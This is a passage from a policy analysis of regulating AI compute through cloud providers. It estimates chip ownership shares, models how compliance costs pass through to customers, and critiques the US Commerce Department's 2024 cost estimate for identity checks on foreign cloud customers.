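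Optimism alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two firms are probably counting different things. Synergy's total for 2025 already looks high for companies that mainly rent out chips. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. If that means revenue, those 16 companies earned little more than $3 billion of the quarter's $9 billion. Neither forecast reliably shows how many chip-renting companies a regulator will have to deal with.

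There are already at least dozens of neoclouds, and some are the most plausible alternatives for a customer who wants to avoid an American provider. Nvidia made about 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue from what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects that foreign governments support to build up domestic capacity. It names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main locations. Companies, many of them local neoclouds, own most of these projects. The owners' customers may escape American rules for cloud providers, but the chips are still American products subject to US export controls.

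### Which countries have AI chips for rent

Epoch's data do not include location, so a chip that it assigns to Microsoft could be in Virginia or Malaysia. For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, a team at Oxford, recorded location by checking which cloud regions of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent offered AI chips. They sorted countries into a "Compute North", with chips suited to training advanced models, a "Compute South", with chips better suited to running finished ones, and "Compute Deserts", where none of the six companies offered AI chips.

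The team's 2025 paper, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, widened the census to nine providers with about 70% of the world market. It found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, which leaves about 160 countries with none.

Epoch's estimates put American companies far ahead on the paper's other two tests of a country's control, who owns the data centres and who supplies their chips. The American companies that Epoch lists by name owned at least 78% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents, and Google's TPUs made up nearly a fifth. AMD and Amazon, both American, supplied much of the rest. The exception is Huawei, which overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the main source of AI compute in China but has no significant sales of AI chips elsewhere. A country outside China that builds its own data centres and finds a local company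 to run them will therefore almost certainly still use American chips.

The Oxford census shows where a customer can rent AI chips, but it is a poor measure of how much computing power a country has. It counts each region once, whether the region has a few hundred AI chips or a hundred thousand. It also leaves out sites that serve a single customer, such as the Abilene campus, which has about half as much compute as Epoch attributes to all Chinese companies combined. A country whose only AI chips belong to a small local provider would appear to have none.

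### How many companies a rule would have to cover

A government that wanted its rules to reach half of the world's AI chips would need to cover only Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which together own roughly 54%. This estimate comes from subtracting Meta's and Oracle's shares from the 71% that Epoch attributes to the five largest owners. Meta's 2.3 million H100 equivalents are about 12% of the world total. Oracle probably has about 5%, since it bought at most 8% of Nvidia's chips in its biggest year and smaller shares before that. If Google's holdings are at the bottom of their estimated range, the three companies would only just reach half.

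The table adds companies step by step and compares their combined share of AI chips with Synergy's measure of their share of cloud revenue in late 2025.

| Companies covered | AI chips (%) | Cloud revenue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25 | 14 |
| Add Microsoft and Amazon | 54 | 63 |
| Add Meta | 66 | 63 |
| Add Oracle | 71 | 66 |
| Add CoreWeave | 75 | 67 |
| Add xAI | 78 | 67 |

The three cloud leaders had a smaller share of AI chips than of cloud revenue, because companies such as Meta and xAI bought large numbers of chips without selling cloud services. A government would have to cover five companies to reach 70% of the chips, and each company after the seventh would add little. Chinese companies have just over 5%, and the other 17% or so is spread among smaller neoclouds, businesses, research institutions and buyers of smuggled chips. Even with China's cooperation, a government would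 have to cover many small firms to reach 90%.

A rule that applied only to rented chips would cover far fewer chips. It would exclude Meta's 12%, xAI's 3%, which xAI was not yet renting out in 2025, and the two thirds of Google's chips that serve Google's own products and models. That leaves about 47% of the world's AI chips, before subtracting the ones Microsoft and Amazon use themselves. DeepMind, Meta and xAI, three of the five leading developers, run mainly on chips that they or their parent companies own, so the rule would also miss most of their compute. To oversee those three, a government would have to regulate them directly as AI developers.

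## The theory of regulating through a few providers

The hypothetical Jakarta company that rents 64 AI chips has no office or bank account in the United States, so an American regulator that fined it might never collect the money. Its cloud provider has both and can also switch off the chips. Lawyers call a company in the provider's position an intermediary because it stands between a government and the people whose conduct the government wants to change.

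### Why regulate the provider instead of the customer

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are neither the main perpetrators nor the main beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. A cloud provider can hinder an AI training run by refusing to rent out the chips, much as an accountant can hinder a fraud by refusing to sign the accounts.

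Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, explained when it makes economic sense to hold an intermediary liable for harm done by others. The law has little reason to involve an intermediary if wrongdoers are easy to find, can pay for the harm they cause and can bargain with the intermediary over who carries the risk. If wrongdoers are out of reach, the intermediary is a good substitute target when it can detect or deter what they do. It can also make sense to charge the intermediary for harm it cannot prevent, because it will then raise its prices and the harmful activity will shrink.

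Meeting these conditions isn't enough to justify a rule. A telephone company could deter crank calls by monitoring calling patterns, but Lichtman and Posner doubt that it should have to, because the monitoring would invade privacy and interfere with legitimate calls, and so do more harm than the crank calls do.

The theory applies well to foreign customers who hide behind resellers or front companies, but less well to OpenAI and Anthropic, because the US government knows who they are and can regulate them directly. Heim and colleagues accept this in *Governing Through the Cloud* and present rules for providers as an addition to rules for developers. A regulator could still compare a provider's records with what the developer reports.

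Governments already use intermediaries in this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and turn some of them away, and banks look for money laundering. In a message that McCullagh (2005) circulated on a mailing list, Seth Belzley noted that payment companies had agreed to stop online cigarette sales. Belzley and Ronald Mann argued that putting responsibility on such companies was probably the most effective way to end some illegal conduct online.

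Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, found that American regulators had begun giving these duties to some of the country's largest companies. BP has to audit the operators of offshore oil platforms, and American Express has to monitor independent debt collectors. Agencies with small budgets like the arrangement because they already supervise these companies and don't have to start overseeing a new industry. Hyperscalers are in a similar position because they already employ people to comply with privacy law, report child abuse material and protect health and defence data.

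Having few providers also makes it harder for a banned customer to get service. Suppose such a customer applies to every provider, and each has a 5% chance of accepting it by mistake. The chance that at least one accepts is 14% with three providers (1 − 0.95³) and 79% with 30. This assumes that the providers make their mistakes independently. If they all consult the same list, a front company that fools one will probably fool the rest, and the number of providers matters less.

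### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) have a similar theory about states. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, they argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can use it against other countries. The state can collect the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch everyone. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

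The theory's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. American and European banks founded it in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by the bank that became Citibank. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. SWIFT itself became a chokepoint that governments could use. The United States obtained its records to trace terrorist funds after the attacks of September 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European sanctions.

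To use a hub, a state needs authority over it and the laws and agencies to exercise that authority. Farrell and Newman give the internet as an example. The National Security Agency collected huge amounts of foreign data from American technology companies, but the United States had no comparable legal means of making those companies cut other countries off. It also had a commercial and diplomatic interest in keeping the internet open.

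Cloud computing seems to be moving from a position like the internet's towards one like SWIFT's. New Paradigms Forum's *Weaponized Interdependence, U.S. Economic Statecraft, and Chinese Grand Strategy* counts hyperscalers among the hubs that give a state this kind of power, since users who want to leave may have nowhere else to go. The November 2026 licensing rule for remote access provides some of the legal means of using that power that had been missing.

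The comparison with SWIFT has a weakness, though. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks do, so it can't leave on its own without losing contact with them, whereas the Jakarta company can train its model on any suitable chips, whatever its neighbours use. Cloud providers keep customers through scale, convenience and the cost of moving, which hold them less strongly. Farrell and Newman say that oil is hard to use in this way because buyers can turn to many suppliers. Ordinary cloud computing is probably closer to oil in this respect than large clusters of AI chips are.

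### Who pays for a rule

Pass-through is the part of a cost increase that sellers recover through higher prices. A simple model shows how it depends on the number of providers that a rule covers. In the model, n providers sell the same service, and each has the same constant cost per unit, c. Each decides how much to sell, and the price depends on the total. This is a reasonable starting point for cloud computing, because providers decide how many data centres to build long before they rent them out.

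Let the price be P = a − bQ, where Q is total sales, and a and b are constants that describe demand. If a provider already sells q units, selling one more brings in P but lowers the price of the others, which costs it bq. It therefore expands until P − bq equals its cost per unit. Adding up this condition for all n providers gives nP − bQ = the sum of their costs. Since bQ equals a − P, this becomes:

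P = (a + the sum of the providers' costs) / (n + 1)

A rule that adds a cost of t per unit for m of the n providers raises the sum of the providers' unit costs by mt, so the price rises by mt/(n + 1). With five providers, the price rises by 3t/6, or 0.50t, if the rule covers three of them, and by 5t/6, or about 0.83t, if it covers all five. Five equal firms have a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of 2,000, close to the 2,142 calculated from Gartner's 2024 figures.

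The table gives an example with invented numbers. Running a chip for an hour costs $2.00, the rule adds $0.12 to that, and each provider sells 100,000 chip-hours before the rule. Here a is 8 and b is 0.01, with sales measured in thousands of chip-hours.

| | No rule | Three covered | All five covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per chip-hour | $3.00 | $3.06 | $3.10 |
| Chip-hours sold by each covered provider | – | 94,000 | 98,000 |
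| Chip-hours sold by each exempt provider | 100,000 | 106,000 | – |
| Profit of each covered provider | – | $88,360 | $96,040 |
| Profit of each exempt provider | $100,000 | $112,360 | – |

When the rule covers three providers, customers of the other two also pay six cents more, although their providers have no new costs. A foreign customer that switches to an exempt provider therefore avoids the identity check or the reporting requirement but still pays the higher price. Who bears the cost does not depend on whether the law charges the provider or the customer. Economists have long known this about taxes in competitive markets, and *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2013) extended the principle to markets with few sellers.

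Foreign customers would pay much of the cost of a US rule that raises cloud prices. The United States makes up 44% of world cloud spending, so if every customer faced the same percentage increase, foreigners would pay 56% of it. The true share is probably lower, because China's market is largely separate. Some rules add costs only for foreign accounts, as identity checks on foreign customers would. Foreign customers then pay the whole increase if providers charge them separately, but domestic customers share it if providers keep one price list. In either case, the government has a reason to give the cost too little weight, because many of the people paying it are not its voters.

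The table also shows why it is hard to get other countries to join. Heim and colleagues say that their scheme depends on several countries adopting it, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. The three covered providers would want this too, because each loses about 12% of its profit when the rule covers only them and 4% when it covers everyone. But if a country that is home to an exempt provider joins, its provider's profit falls from $112,360 to $96,040 and its customers pay another four cents an hour. It needs some other reason to join, such as sharing the concern about dangerous AI or wanting access to American chips.

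### How well the simple model holds up

In this model, customers bear less of a new cost when there are fewer providers. If a rule adds t to the unit cost of all n providers, the price rises by nt/(n + 1), which is half of t for a monopoly and 95% of t for 20 firms. A monopolist absorbs more because it already charges well above cost, so raising its price further would lose it profitable sales. Its customers are still worse off than those of the 20 firms because they were already paying more.

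Ritz (2019), in *Does competition increase pass-through?*, showed that this result depends on costs being constant. If each extra unit costs more to supply than the last, competitive industries may pass on less of a cost increase than monopolies. In one of Ritz's examples, which has a straight demand curve, when costs are constant a competitive industry passes on all of a cost increase and a monopoly passes on half. If the cost of an extra unit instead rises by 2% for every 1% increase in output, Ritz's formula implies that the competitive industry passes on 20% and the monopoly 25%.

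Ritz's extreme case is the most relevant to AI chips. If every provider has already rented out all its chips, a new cost doesn't change how many are available, so the price stays the same and the providers bear the whole cost. During a chip shortage, providers might therefore not pass a modest compliance cost on to customers until they decide how much new capacity to build.

A shortage only among the exempt providers has the opposite effect. If the two exempt providers in the example had no spare chips, they couldn't take customers from the other three, and the price would rise by three quarters of the cost, or nine cents instead of six.

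Studies of other industries don't settle which case is typical. In the highly concentrated American cement industry, Miller, Osborne and Sheu (2017), in *Pass-through in a concentrated industry*, found that companies passed on more than the full change in their fuel costs. The Boston Fed's *Cost-Price Relationships in a Concentrated Economy* reports that pass-through is 27% greater when concentration is higher by about the amount it rose between 2005 and 2019. Both results contradict the simple model's prediction that concentration protects customers.

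The model better predicts the difference between covering some firms and covering all of them. Muehlegger and Sweeney (2022), in *Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks*, separated cost changes at American oil refineries into those that affected one firm, a region or the whole industry. Refineries passed on almost none of a cost change that affected only one firm, but all of one that affected the whole industry. Oxera's *If you don't know, you can pass* explains that a company whose rivals escape a cost may have to absorb it to stay competitive. For cloud regulation, it seems safer to rely on this difference than on any exact percentage.

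### Switching costs and contracts

In the model, customers can move between providers at no cost, but the Jakarta company would have to copy its data, adapt its software and learn another provider's system. Its six weeks of computing come to about 64,500 chip-hours. If its provider added the full 12 cents to the price, the company would pay about $7,700 more, and it would stay if moving cost more than that. Covered providers would therefore lose fewer sales than the table shows, and exempt ones would gain fewer.

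When a rule raises a provider's costs, customers who can't easily switch don't necessarily pay more of the increase. If the provider already charges them as much as they are willing to pay, it can't raise their prices, and the rule reduces its profit instead. But a provider often uses the same price list for new and existing customers, and keeps prices down to attract new ones. If all its rivals face the same cost, they will probably raise their prices, so the provider can raise its own without losing new business. Its existing customers then pay the higher prices too.

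Contracts mostly affect when a provider can pass the cost of regulation on to its customers. A customer with a fixed price for three years pays nothing extra until renewal, unless the contract lets the provider charge for changes in the law. A large AI developer may have the bargaining power to refuse such a clause, while a small foreign company renting by the hour has no fixed price to protect it. But the small company can leave at any time, while the developer may have committed to spending billions with the same provider over several years.

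### Fixed costs fall hardest on small providers

Writing a customer identification program, buying the software and hiring a lawyer cost about the same whether a provider has a hundred customers or a million. These fixed costs don't affect the price in the model, because selling one more chip-hour doesn't add to them, but they do affect which companies stay in business.

If the fixed cost were $1 million a year, it would equal less than 0.002% of Amazon's 2024 IaaS revenue but a fifth of the revenue of a provider with $5 million in sales. The small provider might close, sell itself to a larger one or stop accepting foreign customers.

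Losing a provider can hurt customers more than the cost itself. If one of the five equal providers in the example left the market, the price would rise from $3.00 to $3.20, twice the increase from charging all five the extra 12 cents an hour. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index would rise from 2,000 to 2,500. Losing a provider much smaller than the others would have much less effect, though it might matter a lot to customers in a country where it is the only local provider.

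Legal scholars disagree about whether holding intermediaries responsible favours large firms. Chander (2014), in *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, argued that strict liability for intermediaries in Europe and Asia, together with privacy and intellectual property rules, held back local internet companies, while lighter American law helped Silicon Valley grow. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, reply that companies routinely make this argument to avoid regulation. They cite a study of American industries between 1967 and 1980, in which greater liability led to roughly 20% more small corporations.

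That study is weak evidence about cloud providers. A small company can enter a hazardous business because it has little to lose in a lawsuit, but a small cloud provider has to pay for an identity-checking system before it has any customers. Regulators could exempt small providers, but banned customers could then use those providers instead.

### Customers that providers refuse

A provider can also respond to a rule by turning customers away. The legal scholars Neal Katyal and Assaf Hamdani both warned that internet providers would do this if the law made them responsible for their subscribers, because a provider earns little from a risky subscriber and gets little of the benefit the subscriber gains from the service.

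Spier and Van Loo show the problem with an example. A platform earns 30 from hosting a user who provides 15 of benefit to other people and causes 40 of harm. Hosting this user is worthwhile overall, since 30 plus 15 is more than 40. But if the platform has to pay for all the harm, it would lose 10 by hosting the user, so it removes them. If it pays 25, which is the harm minus the benefit to other people, it keeps the user and earns 5.

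The same thing could happen to the Jakarta company. At the prices in the table, its provider would earn about $64,500 from the six weeks. If the provider thinks there is a 1% chance that the company is a front, and the penalty for serving a front is $10 million, the expected penalty is $100,000. That is more than the provider would earn, so it would refuse the company even though it thinks the company is almost certainly legitimate.

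Lichtman and Posner accept that providers would exclude too many people but don't think this justifies immunity. They point out that restaurants bring business to neighbouring shops, yet nobody suggests suspending the health code to encourage more restaurants. They would instead use a tax break or another subsidy to keep subscribers online. This is a good answer within one country but much less convincing for foreign customers, whose cloud bills the US government is unlikely to subsidise.

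Spier and Van Loo suggest some remedies that would work across borders. The law could punish platforms only if they failed to take reasonable care, and could require them to give notice and a chance to appeal before removing anyone. A cloud provider that had carried out the required checks would then owe nothing if a customer fooled it, so the refusal in Jakarta would no longer make financial sense.

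Higher prices can also drive away legitimate customers before harmful ones. Spier and Van Loo describe an earlier analysis of gun makers' liability, by Bruce Hay and Spier, in which criminals will pay more for a gun than hunters will. When liability raises the price, hunters stop buying first. A government-funded smuggling network may likewise care less about price than a start-up does.

### Whether providers make good enforcers

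Van Loo warns that powerful companies could gain broad, unaccountable authority. They enforce the rules through private contracts, usually without the public consultation or court review that would apply to an agency. But Van Loo also suggests they might be more accountable than traditional gatekeepers such as accountants, because agencies already supervise them closely and because they often sell directly to the public and so have a reputation to protect.

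Cloud providers benefit more from the first reason than the second because most of their revenue comes from businesses. A regulator may also come to depend on the companies it supervises. It needs their engineers to explain what is technically possible, and it can't credibly threaten to close a provider that holds the government's own data. In the model, each covered provider gains when the rule extends to its rivals, and a large provider may also welcome fixed costs that small competitors can't afford. This makes it hard to judge such a company's motive when it lobbies for stricter rules.

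Van Loo's argument depends on who pays whom. An auditor is in a weak position because the company it audits can hire another, while BP is in a strong one because platform operators want its business. Cloud providers are in the auditor's position, since AI developers pay them. CoreWeave, for instance, depends heavily on Microsoft and OpenAI and would lose a lot of money by cutting either off, while Amazon could easily afford to lose the Jakarta company. Providers are therefore likely to be strictest with small foreign customers and most lenient with the developers that worry regulators most, unless the government makes the important decisions itself.

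Some providers would also be policing their competitors or partners. Kamila Benzina points out that the hyperscalers have a motive to disadvantage customers who compete with them, and this applies to AI as well. Google rents chips to Anthropic while developing its own models, so it would benefit from a detailed report on Anthropic's training runs. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, so it might be inclined to overlook a problem there.

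Heim and colleagues would rely mostly on information that providers already have for billing and operations, and would treat a company's own AI division as a customer so that it couldn't avoid the rules by calling its work internal. This would limit what Google learns about Anthropic and subject Google's own models to the same rules. Google would still have an incentive to report its rival more readily than itself, so someone outside the company would have to check its reporting.

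Relying on a few firms also means that one failure affects many people. Farrell and Newman recall that in 2008 a ship's anchor cut two undersea cables near Egypt, and large parts of the Middle East and South Asia lost their connections. Heim and colleagues stress that a large provider can spend more on security and protect all its customers at once, though they concede that attackers have succeeded against such companies too. Cloud outages would occur without any regulation, but a rule adds a store of identity records that hackers would want, and the risk that a faulty screening system at a provider with a third of the market wrongly locks out thousands of customers.

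### When customers and countries look for a way out

Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network only while leaving would be worse for them. After the United States moved to cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers, China's government reconsidered its dependence on foreign chips. Western threats to exclude Russia from SWIFT made Russia more interested in other payment systems. Each use of a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to build a way around it, even if they only fear being targeted next.

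Customers can also bypass the intermediary. Jonathan Zittrain made this point about file sharing in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006). The company Grokster lost in court, but this had no practical effect on the use of file-sharing software because newer systems had no central service to shut down. An AI developer can similarly avoid cloud providers by buying its own chips. But building a data centre is far harder than installing a file-sharing program, so only a few very large developers can do this, and a government can regulate them directly.

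Companies can escape regulation more cheaply by changing their corporate structure. Lichtman and Posner criticise courts for letting taxi companies limit their liability by registering each cab as a separate firm. A rule that covers American cloud companies but not their foreign subsidiaries, like the one proposed in 2024, encourages providers to use separate firms in the same way.

How quickly this happens depends on the alternatives. A retailer can move its website to an exempt provider within months, while a developer that needs 100,000 advanced chips in one place may find that only American companies have them. Chokepoints therefore last longest for the largest AI projects. But a government that uses them often, for purposes other countries don't share, gives those countries a stronger reason to pay for a replacement.

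### Competition policy and compute governance

Competition authorities want more cloud providers and want customers to be able to switch between them easily. In principle, their success would make it harder for a government to oversee AI through the cloud, because oversight is easier when there are few providers and customers rarely switch.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge the competition concern but expect their scheme to have a limited effect on the market. It would cover only providers that can support very large AI projects, and customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Their expectation seems right for a scheme with such a high threshold. The effect of identity checks on every foreign account would not be limited in this way, because they would burden small providers too.

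The conflict also depends on what the government wants providers to do. Heim and colleagues note that banks already verify their customers, even though there are far more banks than providers able to support the most advanced AI. Record keeping could therefore still work in a much more competitive cloud market. Cutting off a customer would be harder, because it works only if every suitable provider refuses.

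Where the new competitors come from matters even more. Suppose the three covered providers in the earlier example split into six, all still under American law. With eight providers in total, the price falls from $3.00 to $2.67 without the rule, or to $2.75 with it, and the rule covers three quarters of the market. If three new exempt providers enter instead, the price with the rule is even lower, at $2.71, but the covered share falls below 38%. The US government could therefore break up its largest cloud companies and keep most of its oversight, while European governments that build up local providers reduce American oversight even if their only aim is lower prices.

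Measures that make switching easier have a less predictable effect. A competition authority might require providers to let customers take their data and software with them cheaply. Customers who move from Amazon to Google remain under American law, but the same measure also makes it cheaper to move to Alibaba. An authority can't easily design the measure to help with one move and not the other.

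## What the US government estimated customer checks would cost

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department estimated that identity checks on foreign cloud customers would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The Department did not estimate the cost to the foreign customers who would have had to pass the checks.

### What the proposal required

The proposal carried out two executive orders. Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, required the Department to make American IaaS providers verify their foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers and moving on before investigators could trace them. President Biden's order 14110 on AI, signed in October 2023, extended the checks to the customers of foreign resellers and added a requirement to report on AI training.

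The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft rules would have required each provider to write a customer identification program, a procedure for establishing who its customers are. Before opening an account, the Jakarta company would have had to give its name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number. It would also have had to name anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it, and the provider would have verified those people too. The provider would have logged the internet addresses from which the company used its account, and kept all these records for two years after the account closed. Providers could have chosen how to verify customers, as long as the method gave them a "reasonable belief" that they knew who each customer was.

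If a provider knew that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, it would also have had 15 days to report this. The report would have included the estimated number of computing operations, the dates, the type of chip, how the customer protected the finished model and any thefts in the past four years. The Department planned to define such models later, and order 14110 set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If the Jakarta company's 64 chips were Nvidia H100s, each running at its full 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for six weeks, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²³ operations, or 0.2% of the threshold.

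American providers would also have had to collect an identification program from each foreign reseller, certify it to the Department every year and hand over a copy within ten days if asked. If a reseller did not fix a known problem, the provider would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

Two "special measures" in the draft went further. One would have let the Secretary of Commerce ban or restrict accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for cyberattacks or supplying them to attackers. The other would have let the Secretary do the same to everyone in a country where a "significant number" of people did either, though the draft did not define "significant". Before imposing a measure, the Secretary would have had to consider its effect on legitimate business. The measure would have lapsed after a year unless the Secretary renewed it.

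Providers could have avoided the identity checks by setting up an approved program to detect and stop abuse of their services. The Department would have given credit for sharing threat data with other providers and for voluntarily helping the police. The exemption did not cover the AI reports, and the Department did not exempt small providers. Civil penalties would have reached the greater of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, and a deliberate violation could have brought a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison.

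### How the Department reached its figures

The low estimate assumes 25 affected companies, a core group of IaaS providers operating in the United States. The high estimate adds all 1,812 American firms that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020, for a total of 1,837. The Department of Commerce admitted that most of these resellers probably did not sell cloud services, but included them all because it had no count of the ones that did.

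It then estimated the cost of seven tasks. The table shows the yearly cost of each, with one-off costs spread over ten years at a discount rate of 7%.

| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Writing an identification program | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking new customers | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the program | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
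| Certifying it each year | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Explaining the rule to foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Reports on resellers and AI training | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

The low total here differs slightly from the published $270,672, which the Department took from a second calculation that used 3%. The mistake matters little because the high estimate is more than 600 times the low one.

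Most of this gap comes from the number of firms. In the low estimate, 20 firms have to write a program, since the Department assumed that a fifth of the 25 already had one. In the high estimate, all 1,837 do, which is 92 times as many. The cost per firm rises only sevenfold, from about $13,500 to $93,500 a year. So the range is wide mainly because the Department was unsure whether telephone companies sell cloud computing.

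The Department assumed that an operations manager would take 20 minutes to check one customer, which comes to $39 at $118 an hour, including benefits and overheads. It also assumed that each firm would check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year. In the low estimate, 20 firms check a total of 2,000 new foreign customers a year. That must be too low if the core group includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as it presumably does. The high estimate implies 1.8 million checks, a more believable total, but it assumes that a small telephone reseller has as many new foreign cloud customers as Amazon.

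In another sign of haste, the Department estimated that reviewing the paperwork would cost the government $409,200, but the numbers it gave for this calculation (500 notifications, two staff, ten hours each and $102.30 an hour) multiply to just over $1 million.

The high estimate of $171.7 million is about 0.1% of worldwide IaaS revenue in 2024, which Gartner puts at $171.8 billion. Some of that revenue went to Chinese and other companies outside the rule. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took about $121 billion of it, and the high estimate is 0.14% of that. In the earlier pricing example, a rule added 12 cents an hour to the cost of a $3.00 service, or 4% of the price, which is nearly 30 times as large a percentage. If the Department's high figure is even roughly right, most customers would barely notice the effect on prices.

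### Whether the figures are too low

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud companies, made the most detailed criticism of these figures. It argued that the Department had picked the wrong industry category. The census category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting is closer to the rule's definition of IaaS and includes over 17,000 American businesses. The criticism of the method is fair, but many of those businesses probably do not sell IaaS either.

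The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also compared the $39 check with a 2022 survey of banks, in which a single customer review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took between 31 and 210 days. The comparison is weak because banks have to look for money laundering, which can mean tracing where a client's money came from, whereas a cloud provider would have needed only a reasonable belief about who its customer was. The survey's publisher, Fenergo, also sells compliance software to banks.

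Set-up costs are a better objection. One of the group's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to start an identification program, because its sign-up system was not built to examine identity documents. The Department allowed $9,440 for this, or 80 hours of a manager's time. Its tables include only the wages of managers and lawyers, with nothing for engineers, software, outside verification services or secure storage. Under the Department's method of spreading costs over ten years, $1 million comes to about $133,000 a year, which is more than the high estimate allows for everything a firm would have to do. The member had an interest in giving a high figure, but building such a system would surely cost more than two weeks of a manager's time.

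The next table shows how the total changes with different inputs. The figure of 10 million accounts is invented because providers do not publish how many new foreign accounts they open.

| Assumptions | Yearly cost | Share of 2024 IaaS revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Department's low estimate | $0.3 million | 0.0002% |
| 25 providers at the high cost per firm | $2.3 million | 0.001% |
| Department's high estimate | $172 million | 0.1% |
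| 25 providers with 10 million new accounts in all | $391 million | 0.2% |
| High estimate, but $500 a check | $1.0 billion | 0.6% |
| 17,000 firms at the high cost per firm | $1.6 billion | 0.9% |
| High estimate, but $4,500 a check | $8.4 billion | 4.9% |

The direct cost of customer checks stays below 1% of revenue unless they cost as much as the most expensive bank reviews. The Department built its estimate badly, but it was probably right that the direct cost would be small for the industry as a whole.

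Individual customers differ widely from the average, however. The Jakarta company's order is worth about $193,500 at $3.00 per chip-hour, so a $39 check would add 0.02%. A customer renting a small virtual server for $5 a month pays $60 a year, and the same check would cost nearly two thirds of that. The rule also covered free trials, which bring in no revenue. Providers would probably have ended free trials for foreigners or raised the minimum price of a foreign account.

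The checks would also have applied to American customers, because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking everyone. The draft required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American. This would have raised the total cost and spread some of it to domestic customers.

### What the estimate left out

The Department noted that foreign resellers would pay for their own compliance, but did not estimate how much. It said it could not count the resellers because American providers keep their lists of them secret. Roughly estimated at the Department's own rates, a reseller would spend about $11,200 on reading the rule and writing a compliance program, then between $6,600 and $43,200 a year on updates and certification, not counting the cost of checking customers. For a reseller that sells $200,000 of cloud capacity a year, the lower yearly figure would be 3.3% of sales.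 A reseller in Jakarta might pay much less, because wages are lower there than in the United States.

The estimate also omits delay. The draft required a provider to verify customers before opening their accounts, although the Department asked for comments on whether to let customers start sooner. Most cloud checks would be much faster than a bank's, but they could take longer for companies with owners in several countries or papers that an American verification service does not recognise. If the Jakarta company's check took 31 days, the shortest time in the bank survey, its six-week project would take almost three quarters longer.

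The Department also did not put a value on lost privacy. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition was most concerned about people under repressive governments who use virtual private networks and other proxy services to hide what they read or write. Nearly all of them are foreign, so they would have had to identify themselves to an American company or go without these services.

Some customers would have failed the checks, and providers would have refused others without checking them. For an order the size of the Jakarta company's, the maximum civil penalty would have been $387,000. The provider would earn about $64,500 from the order, so it would refuse only if it thought a penalty was at least 17% likely. For a customer paying $60 a year, a $250,000 penalty would outweigh the revenue if the risk were 1 in 4,000. Providers would therefore have been most likely to turn away small foreign customers.

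The "reasonable belief" standard, which resembles the reasonable-care rule that Spier and Van Loo recommend, should have limited such refusals. But the draft did not explain how much checking would be enough, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition predicted that cautious providers would demand far more documents than they needed. The draft required each provider to have some form of redress for people who failed a check, but let the provider choose the form.

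The largest omission may be the special measures. The seven tasks don't include the sales that American providers would lose if the Secretary cut off a whole country, or the harm to that country's legitimate businesses. These losses would be hard to estimate in advance because they depend on which country is cut off. But without them, the high estimate is not really an upper limit on the proposal's cost.

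The Department did not quantify the benefits. It called the potential costs of attacks "undoubtedly high" but had no data on how many attackers rented American servers, or how many of them an identity check would stop. To justify its cost under the high estimate, the rule would have had to prevent $171.7 million of damage a year, which one or two serious attacks could cause. It is unclear whether the rule would have prevented any. In September 2023 the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives, concluded that checks on foreign customers were "unlikely to decrease" abuse, because attackers could use stolen identities or take over someone else's account. The committee's members had reasons to oppose a new burden on their companies, but the Department offered no evidence against their conclusion.

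### How industry and privacy groups responded

The Department received 21 comments when it first asked for views in 2021. Most commenters worried about the cost, but many still supported record keeping across a wide range of services. The Motion Picture Association wanted the rule to cover web hosting and domain registration as well, presumably to help film studios find the owners of pirate sites. By contrast, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called the identity checks "particularly problematic" in its *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021).

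The 2024 proposal drew nearly 500 comments (Friedman, 2024, *BSA’s Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*). The two largest providers, Amazon and Microsoft, both objected, even though fixed costs would have given them an advantage over smaller rivals. Amazon argued that the rule would be ineffective and could push customers towards foreign cloud companies or less secure machines of their own (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft wanted the Commerce Department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

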